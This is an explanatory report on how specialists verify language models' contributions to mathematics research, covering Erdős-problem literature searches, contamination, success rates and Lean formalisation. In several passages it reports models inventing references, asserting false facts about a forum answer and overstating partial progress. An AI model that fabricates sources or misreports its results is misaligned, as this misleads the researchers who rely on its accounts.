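# Expert-verified use of language models in mathematics and science: what the demonstrations show

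## What an expert-verified demonstration is

An expert-verified demonstration is a published account in which a specialist uses a language model on a real research task, such as tracking down an old theorem or sharpening an inequality, and vouches for the result. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, produce text in reply to written requests. Mathematicians took up the models in earnest in 2025. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that this was the year AI "really started being useful for many different tasks".

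In *First Proof*, published in February 2026, eleven mathematicians took it as settled that language models were useful to their profession for searching the literature, finding errors in manuscripts, writing code and discussing ideas (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They did not yet know how well the same systems could solve research questions "without an expert in the loop". An expert is in the loop if they choose the problem, prompt, correct, select or repair while the work is going on, but not if they only judge the finished output. Most demonstrations have an expert in the loop, so they measure what a specialist and a model can do together.

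Language models can do much more than they could in February. First Proof (2026) reported that in October 2026 the best system in the project's third round answered nine of ten unpublished research problems correctly with no human input. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The modest claims of 2025 describe what models could do then and are a poor guide to what they can do now.

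### What the model has read and what a computer can check

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text, its training data, collected up to a cutoff date. If that text contains a proof, the model may reproduce it without naming a source. In the Google DeepMind paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call this "subconscious plagiarism". Many systems can also search the web while they work, so they can find pages newer than the cutoff. A problem is contaminated if all or most of its answer is available in the training data or through web search.

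Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model repeats a finished solution from the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can count as legitimate research. The two are hard to tell apart, which is one reason Abouzaid and colleagues gave for using only questions whose answers had never been online.

Many demonstrations take their problems from a single website, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester launched in 2023 to collect the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and track their solution. It listed 1,179 problems in early 2026, and 652 were open in August. "Open" means that the site records no solution, though one may exist elsewhere. The problems also vary enormously in difficulty. Bloom has criticised using them to measure AI, because many of the ones AI solved were obscure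 and needed only a small change to a well-known technique. He makes an exception for a few, such as the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of numerous papers.

Lean is a programming language for proofs. A mathematician or a model writes the statement and the argument as code, which is called formalisation, and a core program called the kernel accepts the code only if every step follows. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that this statement matches the question the mathematician had in mind, and Lean does not check whether a theorem is new or whether anyone understands the proof. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the mathematician Kevin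 Buzzard said of it, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

### The stages of a demonstration

A demonstration usually has seven stages: choosing the problem, prompting, generating, selecting, checking, repairing and publishing. The work often returns to an earlier stage. Both people and software can act at nearly every stage.

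Choosing a problem is part of the work, because the choice can draw on a specialist's sense of what the model can and cannot do. Feng and colleagues admit that their successes were rare and that finding them may require this sense. Models can also help choose problems. After Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, had solved Erdős problem 1051, mathematicians asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It proposed one, with heuristics in place of a proof, and the mathematicians extended it and proved the result.

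The prompt can contain just the question or additional material. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) describes giving GPT-5 Pro, a slower and stronger version of OpenAI's model at the time, a theorem and an existing proof of it, then asking for a better bound. Anything an expert adds to the plain statement of the problem, in the first prompt or later, counts as guidance, including material such as that proof.

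The machine does the generating, and it may be several models or several calls to one model. Aletheia, for example, is a harness, meaning code that calls a model repeatedly. One component writes a solution, another checks it for flaws and a third revises it. This cycle repeats until the checking component approves the solution or the attempts run out.

When a system produces several answers, either the system or a person has to choose among them. Aletheia's own checking component did part of the selection for 700 Erdős problems, passing 212 responses as possibly correct. OpenAI disclosed that, for some of the first First Proof problems, it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". A mathematician who picks the one sound proof out of five has supplied a judgement that the model did not.

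The next stage, checking, gives these demonstrations their name. It is unavoidable because the models' answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, as Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) point out in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*. The checker may be the person who wrote the prompt, a colleague, a second model or Lean. Feng's team checked in two rounds. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields quickly narrowed down the candidates, and specialists then examined those that remained. When Claude produced a new result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in August 2026, two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the argument while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

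If the checker finds a mistake, someone repairs it, and the amount of repair varies widely. The statistician explained each error to GPT-5 Pro and continued the conversation. Feng's team corrected minor inaccuracies in Aletheia's Erdős solutions themselves. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, working on an inequality about networks, received an outline from Aletheia that contained the crucial ideas, then worked out the details and devised new, simpler proofs. A reader told only that there were "minor human edits" can't tell which of these happened without seeing the edits.

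Publishing a result means deciding who is accountable for it. Feng and colleagues had people write every final paper because they hold that authors must be accountable for their work and only humans can be. The zeta-function paper, by contrast, lists Claude as its author. Its opening note credits one person with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and two others with responsibility for communicating the work. "Guiding" can mean anything from encouraging the model to hinting at the key lemma, so readers also need the prompts to see what that person contributed.

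*AutoResearch AI* (2026), which grades research systems from L0 (wholly human) to L4, calls this division of labour "Human-Verified, AI-Executed" (L2). At that level, the machine may carry out long stretches of the work while people decide whether to accept the results. The statistician's project arguably belongs at L1, "Human-Led, AI-Assisted".

### Tao's template for a capability claim

The claim that "AI can do research mathematics" is too vague to be true or false. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) replaces it with a template: some AI tools, at some expense and under some degree of human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and to some standard of correctness and quality. Each way of filling in the "some"s gives a different conjecture.

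The table fills them in for two claims, a modest one from the statistics paper and a strong one from Adamczewski and Bloom, who gave five models one attempt each at 68 open conjectures from Bloom's catalogue.

| Blank in the template | Modest claim (2025) | Strong claim (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | GPT-5 Pro, through its web interface | A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a published harness |
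| Expense | From a few minutes to 25 minutes of computing per turn | At most $300 and 72 hours per conjecture |
| Supervision | A statistician supplied the starting proof, checked each output and explained the mistakes | None once the attempt began |
| Task | Improve the upper and lower bounds in a theorem | Prove or disprove a conjecture whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal |
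| Field | Mathematical statistics | Mainly number theory, combinatorics and geometry |
| Success rate | One project, so no rate | 2 of 68, or 3% |
| Correctness and quality | Verified by the author | Verified in Lean; experts have still to write full expositions |

The benchmark supports the stronger claim because of its supervision and task rows, even though 66 of its 68 conjectures went unsolved and the statistics paper's single project succeeded. In the statistics paper, the model sharpened arguments for both bounds that started from the human's reasoning, whereas in the benchmark humans only chose and worded the conjectures. The benchmark claim is still some way short of the strongest that the template allows, because it concerns one model (the other four solved nothing) and a small fraction of the problems that model tried.

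Tao complains that much of the public evidence is incomplete. Companies and researchers announce successes but not failures, and they often omit the number of attempts, the computing used, the amount of human help and the degree of contamination. OpenAI said that its ten proofs of August 2026 cost under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution. For OpenAI's much larger October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, could report that 372 of about 4,000 problems were at least partly solved, but they found prompts for only ten of the results.

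Even a carefully reported figure can be mistaken for a measure of something else. Tao cites First Proof's second round, in which seven of ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that this figure combines the four systems' results and is not a 70% score for any one of them.

### Five claims a demonstration may support

A reader can conclude any of five things from a successful demonstration: that the result is correct, that it is new, that the model supplied the decisive step, that the model does this sort of thing reliably, or that it can do it alone. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. The expert's judgment is good evidence that the result is correct, but weaker evidence for the other four.

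Experts also have to check that a correct solution answers the intended question. Feng's team managed to grade 200 of the candidate solutions that Aletheia returned. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on interpretations of his wording that he cannot have intended, often ones that made the problem trivial. A proof checker would have passed all 50 if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings.

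Checking a proof cannot show that the result is new, because novelty depends on the existing literature. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 397, which the catalogue listed as open, but the problem was nearly identical to one from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their sorting of results into new and old as an upper bound on novelty, since someone may later find an earlier solution.

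An account can show that the model supplied the decisive step only if it records who contributed what, and in which order. Feng and colleagues suggest a "Human-AI Interaction Card", a short table of the exchanges with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. They also sort results into three levels: primarily human, collaborative and essentially autonomous. Lee and Seo's paper counts as collaborative because Aletheia provided the strategy and the two mathematicians provided the rigorous proof. Some accounts openly describe a smaller role for the model. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a case study on error bounds for a method of numerical integration, reports that every step required human verification and strategic direction. Such openness is useful because there are incentives to exaggerate. AI companies have obvious reasons to do so, and Feng and colleagues observe that mathematicians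 also gain publicity by overstating what AI did for them.

A system's success rate depends on which total its successes are divided by. Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers are 6.5% of the 200 graded candidates, which is the figure Feng and colleagues give, and a little under 2% of the 700 problems the system attempted. Both figures are accurate, but a mathematician with a new problem can use only the second as a rough guide to what to expect from that system. A demonstration built around one success doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

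In this report, "autonomous" means that no human mathematical or scientific input enters between the statement of the problem and the final output. Feng and colleagues' autonomous level also includes solutions in which people corrected minor inaccuracies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers much more demanding versions of autonomy, including a system that pursues whatever it finds interesting and one that must rediscover all of mathematics from the foundations. First Proof tests only the last stage of research, when the question is already well posed. In their preliminary trials, Abouzaid and colleagues gave each system one attempt and deliberately did not reply to it or run the query again. They expected that they could have gotten better answers by going back and forth with the systems, as the expert in a demonstration normally does.

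## Finding results that already exist

Searching the literature was one of the first research tasks that mathematicians regularly gave to language models, and it is still one of the easiest for an expert to check. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported in February 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by finding solutions already in print. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counted 111 changes from "open" to "solved" from January 2024 through August 2025. The models don't explain all of the faster pace, because Bloom also added a comment section to his site in August 2025 and a community of volunteers formed around it.

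### Why keyword searches miss papers

Keyword search depends on knowing which words a document contains, and mathematicians often don't. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney, later a mathematician at Columbia University, spent some time on Erdős problem 490 before he found that a paper from the 1970s, titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", had already solved it. Formulas are awkward to search for, and two fields may have different names for the same object. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Matlas* that many theorems are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on earlier definitions and results.

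Semantic search gets around some of this by comparing what statements mean instead of how they are worded, as the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues built such a search engine for *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026). A language model described each theorem in a few words of plain English, with no symbols. A second model turned each description into a long list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings got similar lists. The engine converts a user's question in the same way and returns the theorems whose lists are closest to the question's list. With one of the conversion models, the right theorem appeared among the first 20 results for 25% of test questions when the engine compared descriptions, and for 9% when it compared the original formulas.

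A chatbot with web access works more like a research assistant. It runs several ordinary searches, opens the documents and reads them. The user can still paste in the statement itself instead of guessing how an author phrased it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists, gives a good example. In problem 515, Erdős asked about entire functions, which are smooth everywhere in the complex plane. If an entire function f is not a polynomial, is there always a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every positive λ?

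GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, found the answer in a 1984 paper on a seemingly different topic, integrals of e^(−F) where F is a subharmonic function. The value of a subharmonic function at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. The logarithm of |f| is subharmonic, and setting F = λ log|f| turns e^(−F) into 1/|f|^λ, the expression Erdős asked about. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so a search for either would have missed it.

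### The Erdős episode of October 2025

Problem 515 was one of ten that caused a public row. The episode began one evening in October 2025, when Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and noticed problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. The problem concerns a set of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r members. Erdős and a coauthor had asked whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members must make up a non-vanishing fraction of all whole numbers. Their question appeared among many others in a 100-page paper that has roughly 700 citations. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and it found a published solution on the first query.

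Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced the find on X. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) dates his post to 12 October, though Bubeck later gave the date as the 11th. He called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and put "solved" in quotation marks, explaining that the model had found that the problem was solved 20 years earlier.

Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. They used thousands of GPT-5 queries to go through all the problems that the site listed as open. Each prompt gave GPT-5 a link to the problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look online for a full or partial solution even though the site called the problem open. GPT-5 also helped to filter the responses. Sellke reported that they had found solutions to ten problems listed as open and significant partial progress on eleven more. In November,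 Bubeck and colleagues counted ten partial results and one corrected misprint.

Around 17 October, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Many readers took this to mean ten new proofs. The technology news site The Decoder noted that "found solutions", a phrase Bubeck had also used, is ambiguous because it can mean working solutions out or looking them up. The words "previously unsolved" made the second reading much less plausible.

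Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype. Weil's post came down, and Bubeck deleted his. Bubeck later said he had been excited about AI helping researchers navigate existing knowledge, not about it discovering results on its own. In *Erdosgate*, the AI critic Gary Marcus did not believe that Bubeck had simply been misunderstood.

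GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems that a specialist's catalogue listed as open, so it was false that nobody had solved them before. Some of the criticism was wrong too. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had regurgitated answers from the internet "as its own", but it had supplied the references that showed where they came from.

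Marcus's summary, that GPT-5 had crawled the web for solutions to solved problems, is fairer, but in a few cases the model did a little more. One of the partial results concerned problem 750, which is to find a certain kind of infinite network in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper with a proof of a slightly different result, that any m points include nearly m that split into two groups with no links inside either group. Without being prompted, it then noted that the larger group must contain at least half of these points, which answers Erdős's question. This step is easy, but an ordinary search engine would not have supplied it.

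### Checking a paper that the model cites

An expert can check a reference by opening the paper, finding the theorem and seeing whether it answers the question. Bubeck and colleagues report that the references from the October search were generally accurate and easy to verify. They saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely reported finding a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. However, they give no error count, and several of them work for the company that makes the model.

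Reading the paper can still take expertise. The logarithm of |f| is minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the 1984 theorem settles problem 515 only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows this. Sawhney and Sellke had to read closely to confirm that it did, and GPT-5 pointed them to the relevant passages.

Problem 1043 was harder to check. It asks whether a region of the plane defined by a polynomial always has a projection of length at most 2 onto some straight line. Christian Pommerenke had answered no in a 1961 paper, but his answer was a brief comment between two theorems, and even the paper's reviewer for a standard mathematical database overlooked it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs, and Sawhney and Sellke checked them. In both cases the model helped the experts verify what it had found, which is reasonable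 as long as the experts follow the argument themselves and don't just accept the model's explanation.

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge who contributed to the same collection, found that GPT-5 rarely invented references and did so less often than GPT-4. In one exception, GPT-5 Pro had justified a step of a proof with a "semigroup version" of a known theorem. When Gowers asked for details, it cited a nonexistent paper by an author who had written on closely related topics. After he complained that he couldn't find it, the model cited a real paper but got the authors' names wrong. As far as Gowers could tell, that paper contained exactly the result he needed.

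Alexander and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both with web search, and found that they sometimes returned the right result with the wrong theorem number. This error does little harm, because the reader has the right paper and can look for the theorem in it. The researchers counted these answers as misses and don't report how many there were, so their figures measure how often the models found a specific theorem, not how often a citation was accurate. Newer models have since replaced both. Referees for First Proof also found faulty citations in proofs that models had written without expert help.

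Checking a model's citations can catch mistakes in them, but it can't reveal that the model used someone's argument without citing it.

### A useful connection between two fields

An expert can search without a particular paper in mind. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, had just proved a theorem with four coauthors, without GPT-5's help, and wanted to know what it was related to. The theorem is about sets K whose points are lists of d non-negative numbers. A subset A of K is an "α-ratio cover" if, for every point x in K, there is a point y in A such that each coordinate of x is at most α times the matching coordinate of y. Zhivotovskiy and his coauthors proved that every closed, bounded and convex K has a 32-ratio cover with at most 2^(8d) points, however large K is. They wanted this result for estimating mixtures of probability distributions,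 where the coordinates are the mixture's weights.

In August 2025 Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the theorem and asked for similar known results in different areas. One of its suggestions was that his cover was essentially an "approximate Pareto set", a notion from the theory of decisions with competing goals, such as cost and speed. An approximate Pareto set is a short list of options that includes, for every available option, one that is almost as good on every goal. GPT-5 pointed him to a paper from 2000 by the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis.

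Zhivotovskiy says the paper looked so unrelated at first that it could have been mistaken for a hallucination. He had to unpack its proof to see the connection. For points whose coordinates lie between 1/R and R, the proof gives a cover with a factor of 1+ε instead of 32, using on the order of (log R/ε)^(d−1) points, a number that grows with R. Zhivotovskiy's theorem avoids this growth, but only for convex sets and with the much cruder factor of 32. The comparison prompted him and his coauthors to extend their theorem to factors of 1+ε, with a number of points that still doesn't depend on R.

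Zhivotovskiy took some care to avoid contamination. His own paper was not yet public, and he reran the queries in a fresh session for the published account. The account is good evidence that GPT-5 could connect two fields through the content of a theorem, because anyone can compare the two definitions. But it is only one case, and it involves a famous paper. It also doesn't show that the theorem was new, which is one of the first things its prover would want to know.

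### When a search finds nothing

After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began to note on the Erdős site when GPT-5 and other models had searched for a published solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same search would have found a solution if one had been published.

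Alexander and colleagues tested search tools on 111 descriptions of theorems that three mathematicians knew existed and described from memory. ChatGPT 5.2 with web search listed the right theorem among its first 20 results for 19.8% of the descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro for 27.0% and the researchers' own search engine for 45.0%. Google, which can return only papers, not individual theorems, found the right paper for 37.8%.

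These success rates determine how much a failed search should lower a mathematician's estimate that a result has been published. If the estimate starts at 50%, a failed search should lower it to about 44% when the model finds 20% of published results, to about 35% when it finds 45%, and to about 9% when it finds 90%. The test was hard because many of the theorems were minor results deep inside papers, and later models should do better. A second failed search with the same model adds less evidence than the first, because the model is likely to miss the same paper again.

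Some existing solutions are almost inaccessible. GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 281 in January 2026, but the result already followed from an older theorem. That theorem had been printed only on three pages of a 1966 book, which does not seem to be available online. Researchers can also overlook their own work. The First Proof team tested its first set of questions on language models to check that no answers were available, but Scientific American reports that one member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which a web archive had preserved.

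Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, also mistook a known result for a new one at Christmas 2025. They had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so their prompts presented the problem as easier than it was. On Christmas morning Barreto posted the model's proof for problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no human had solved the problem before. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had solved it in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine quotes Barreto's appeal to the site's members to search the literature more carefully: "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching."

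The 1977 paper was not especially hard to find. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia had identified it earlier that December. The October search with GPT-5 had presumably missed it, since the problem was still marked as open.

### The clique-avoiding codes

In the most instructive failure in the GPT-5 collection, the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. The question can be stated in terms of a network of n points with a link between every pair. The clique on a group of two or more points is the set of all links within that group. A "check" is any fixed set of links, and it catches a clique if the two have an odd number of links in common. How many checks does it take to catch every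 clique?

For three points, one check is enough. The check made up of all three links works because it shares one link with any two-point clique and three with the three-point clique, both odd numbers. For n points, n checks always suffice. The probability that r randomly chosen checks all miss a given clique is 1/2^r. There are fewer than 2^n cliques, so the expected number missed by all n random checks is below one. Some choice of n checks must therefore catch every clique.

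GPT-5 produced this argument right away. It then gave a series of faulty proofs that fewer than about n checks could never be enough. It also produced two false claims, that one of the two researchers had already asked the question on an online forum and that the answer received there was n.

When Guruswami and Gopalan objected, GPT-5 gave an elegant and correct proof of a weaker statement, that at least n/2 checks are necessary, rounding down. The proof describes a group of points by n variables, each equal to 1 if the point belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The number of links that a check shares with the group's clique is then a quadratic polynomial in these variables, and the clique escapes the check when this number is even. Escaping all r checks therefore gives r equations of degree two. Another equation, of degree one, restricts the groups to those with an even number of points,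 which excludes single points. The classical Chevalley–Warning theorem implies that such a system can't have exactly one solution if the number of variables exceeds the sum of the degrees, which here is 2r + 1. The empty group is always a solution, so if n is greater than 2r + 1 there must be another, a group of at least two points whose clique escapes every check. Preventing this requires r to be at least (n − 1)/2, which gives the bound because r is a whole number.

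The two researchers then found, without GPT-5, a set of checks that exactly matches this bound. They thought they had fully answered the question, with an AI responsible for half of the proof. But Noga Alon of Princeton University had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier. His construction of the checks differed from theirs, but his proof that fewer checks would not be enough was identical to GPT-5's.

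Guruswami and Gopalan write only that they "soon learned" of Alon's paper, not how. Once they knew of it, they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new query what was known about the problem. It gave the exact answer, sketched both halves of the proof and named the theorem in Alon's paper. This query used a stronger version of the model than the first and asked what was known instead of asking for a solution. One comparison isn't enough to tell which change mattered. Still, asking what is known takes only minutes and might have saved them the embarrassment.

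The two experts rejected the incorrect proofs and accepted the correct one, but checking the mathematics did not show them that the proof was Alon's.

### From copying to recombining

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum of contamination, with a model reproducing a finished proof at one end. Guruswami and Gopalan's case is close to that end, and other Erdős problems fall at various points farther from it.

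Problem 1089 is less clear. After Aletheia solved it, people found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered the question, though the paper's authors apparently hadn't noticed that it was one of Erdős's. Feng and colleagues read the agent's recorded reasoning to make sure that it hadn't copied the solution directly from the literature, but they couldn't rule out that it had learned the idea in training, perhaps from an intermediate source.

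GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 for Barreto and Price in January 2026. Nobody has found an earlier solution, so the result appears to be new, but the method is not. Tao noted that people had proved similar results by similar methods. Barreto stresses that this proof and those of two related problems closely follow earlier human arguments, in this case by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. The model's solution to problem 205 resembles a rough argument that a user had posted in the discussion thread on Bloom's site.

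Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026) give an example of legitimate recombination by an internal OpenAI model. Problem 1141 is about numbers n for which n − k² is prime for every k that has no common factor with n and whose square is less than n. The model proved that there are only finitely many such numbers. The researchers call the proof "a short deduction" from a published theorem about small primes by Paul Pollack, who had not solved the problem himself. Those primes are useful because if n and k² leave the same remainder when divided by a small prime p, then p divides n − k², so n − k² can't be prime unless it equals p.

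Problem 281 doesn't fit neatly on this line. The result had already been proved, but Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, called the model's proof "rather different" from the earlier ones. A published result isn't novel, but contamination depends on whether the model could have seen it, so a model can independently rediscover a result that it never read.

These cases are hard to tell apart because a proof doesn't show where it came from. Guruswami and Gopalan had reason to conclude that GPT-5 had reproduced Alon's argument, since the two were identical. But the Chevalley–Warning theorem is a standard tool for systems of this kind, and a strong student might have thought to use it too. The model's recorded reasoning can show that it looked something up, but not what it reproduced from its training data. Comparing a model's training cutoff with the date of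 a solution helps only if somebody knows that the solution exists.

That leaves searching the literature by hand, which is slow and never quite finished. Feng and colleagues found it longer and harder than any other part of their project, including checking the proofs. They once believed nine of their solutions were new. By February 2026 the number was down to four, and every reduction came from sorting out the literature, not from an error in the mathematics. They think it plausible that people had already found even the remaining four but didn't consider them important enough to publish.

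People also prove things that others have already proved. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints, which found that authors had withdrawn 2.5% of them because the results were already in the literature. But Feng and colleagues say that, in their experience, such duplication is very unusual in human work today. They suspect it happens so often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because many of them are too simple to have attracted attention if a human had found them.

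In January 2026 Tao saw a similar pattern across the Erdős problems that AI had helped to solve. The solutions that models found entirely by themselves were short and mostly used standard techniques, and in many cases, though not all, the literature contained a very similar result with a similar proof. Models have since gone well beyond this, but any published solution can become training data, so a later model that solves the same problem may have been trained on the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore list the solutions that others have published to their benchmark problems but generally avoid linking to them. They made an exception for OpenAI's release of October 2026, which solved many of the problems at once.

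## Translating between fields, formats and formal proof

A mathematician who finds the right paper may still be unable to use its result because it is written in German, in the terms of another field, or in prose that a computer cannot check. Language models now do much of this translation. The work suits them partly because the expert usually has an original to compare the output with, although the comparison varies with the kind of translation.

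| Translation | What goes in | What comes out | What the expert compares | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between human languages | An old paper | An English version, often with explanations | The English argument with the original | The model changes or mends a step without mentioning it |
| Between two fields | A question in one field's terms | A matching notion or formula from another field | The definitions and conditions on both sides | The match rests on a shared word or drops a condition |
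| From a known proof to a similar problem | The proof and the new problem | An adapted proof | The steps that relied on special features of the old problem | One of those steps no longer holds |
| From prose into Lean | A statement, usually with a proof | Code that Lean can check | The formal statement with the intended one | The code compiles but means something else |

### Translations that stay in prose

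In the simplest kind of case, GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs behind Erdős problem 1043 for Sawhney and Sellke. A mathematician who knows no German can check that the English proof is correct, but this doesn't show that the translation is faithful. If the model had filled a gap while translating, readers would credit Pommerenke with a proof he never gave, and only someone who compared the two versions would notice.

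Problem 1196 is a case of translation between fields. Liam Price, one of the two enthusiasts who had mistaken a known result for a new one at Christmas, got a proof of it from ChatGPT. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao explains that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics, which nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. The raw proof was poor, and an expert had to sift through it to understand it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the same method also resolves several conjectures at once.

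Terminology is unreliable when translating between fields. To a number theorist, a Sidon set is a set of numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 3} isn't, because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2. Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, warn that harmonic analysts use the same term for something entirely different. An expert therefore has to compare definitions, as Zhivotovskiy did with his covers and the approximate Pareto sets.

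Sidon sets also appear in a case where a model adapted a known proof. The problem was to build a set of a given size whose sumset, the set of all sums of two members, also has a given size. Nathanson's argument used a Sidon set as a building block. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the model took 17 minutes to produce a construction based on the same idea, with a bound that is clearly the best possible, and two more minutes to write it up as a preprint. The mathematician who had asked then took some time to become convinced that the argument was correct.

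When a model adapts a proof to a new setting, the proof can fail if the model assumes that an old theorem has a version for that setting. GPT-5 Pro made this kind of assumption about a "semigroup version" of a theorem, which Gowers had to track down.

### A human argument in Lean

Translating a theorem into Lean means translating both its statement and its proof. The formal proof doesn't have to follow the original closely, because the kernel checks every step. For example, when a proof needs a number C at least as large as both A and B, an agent may choose A + B + 1 instead of the larger of the two because Lean handles sums more easily. The formal statement, however, must keep the original meaning, and *From Solvers to Research* warns that a translated statement can compile, and even be provable, although its meaning has changed.

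Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon encountered both tasks while working on Erdős problem 707, which concerns perfect difference sets. A set of hours on a clock with v hours is a perfect difference set modulo v if every number from 1 to v − 1 occurs exactly once as a difference between two members. On a seven-hour clock, {1, 2, 4} works because its differences are 1, 2 and 3 in one direction and 6, 5 and 4 in the other. Erdős conjectured that any finite Sidon set fits inside a perfect difference set on a clock of some size, and he once offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof.

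The two mathematicians generated many perfect difference sets by computer, noticed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} never seemed to fit inside one, and proved that it can't. ChatGPT was little help with this proof, even after they knew what they had to show. They later found a 1947 paper in which Marshall Hall Jr. gave a different counterexample in a passing remark, three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. A standard book of unsolved problems cites Hall's paper two sentences before it states the conjecture.

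Both people and models failed here to translate between fields. Alexeev and Mixon think that people who solve Erdős problems may be less familiar with combinatorial designs, the field of Hall's result. Models couldn't find the result even with substantial prompting that it existed. Alexeev and Mixon suspect that a paywall kept most of Hall's paper out of the training data.

They wondered whether Hall's proof had a flaw that everyone else knew about, so they decided to check it in Lean. Neither was a Lean expert, so they explained the argument to ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and had it write the code, which was more than 6,000 lines long and included 169 lemmas. The process took about a week of full-time work, spread over a month, and they found it extremely annoying.

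The hard parts would surprise a mathematician. When they asked ChatGPT only to state a proposition in Lean, it proved the proposition too. But they spent days getting it to prove that a finite collection of things that come in pairs has an even number of members, and the proof ran to 250 lines. Bhavik Mehta pointed out that this fact was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formalised mathematics, and Bloom passed on the point in *Erdos 707* (Xu, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum.

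### A faithful and an unfaithful statement

Alexeev and Mixon had expected to take the formal statement of the conjecture from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public library of open problems in Lean. The version they wanted contained a mistake. In simplified notation, the library's version and the corrected one look like this:

- Unfaithful: `∀ A, Finite A → Sidon A → ∃ B v, A ⊆ B ∧ Perfect B v`
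- Faithful: `∀ A, Finite A → Sidon A → ∃ B v, v ≠ 0 ∧ A ⊆ B ∧ Perfect B v`

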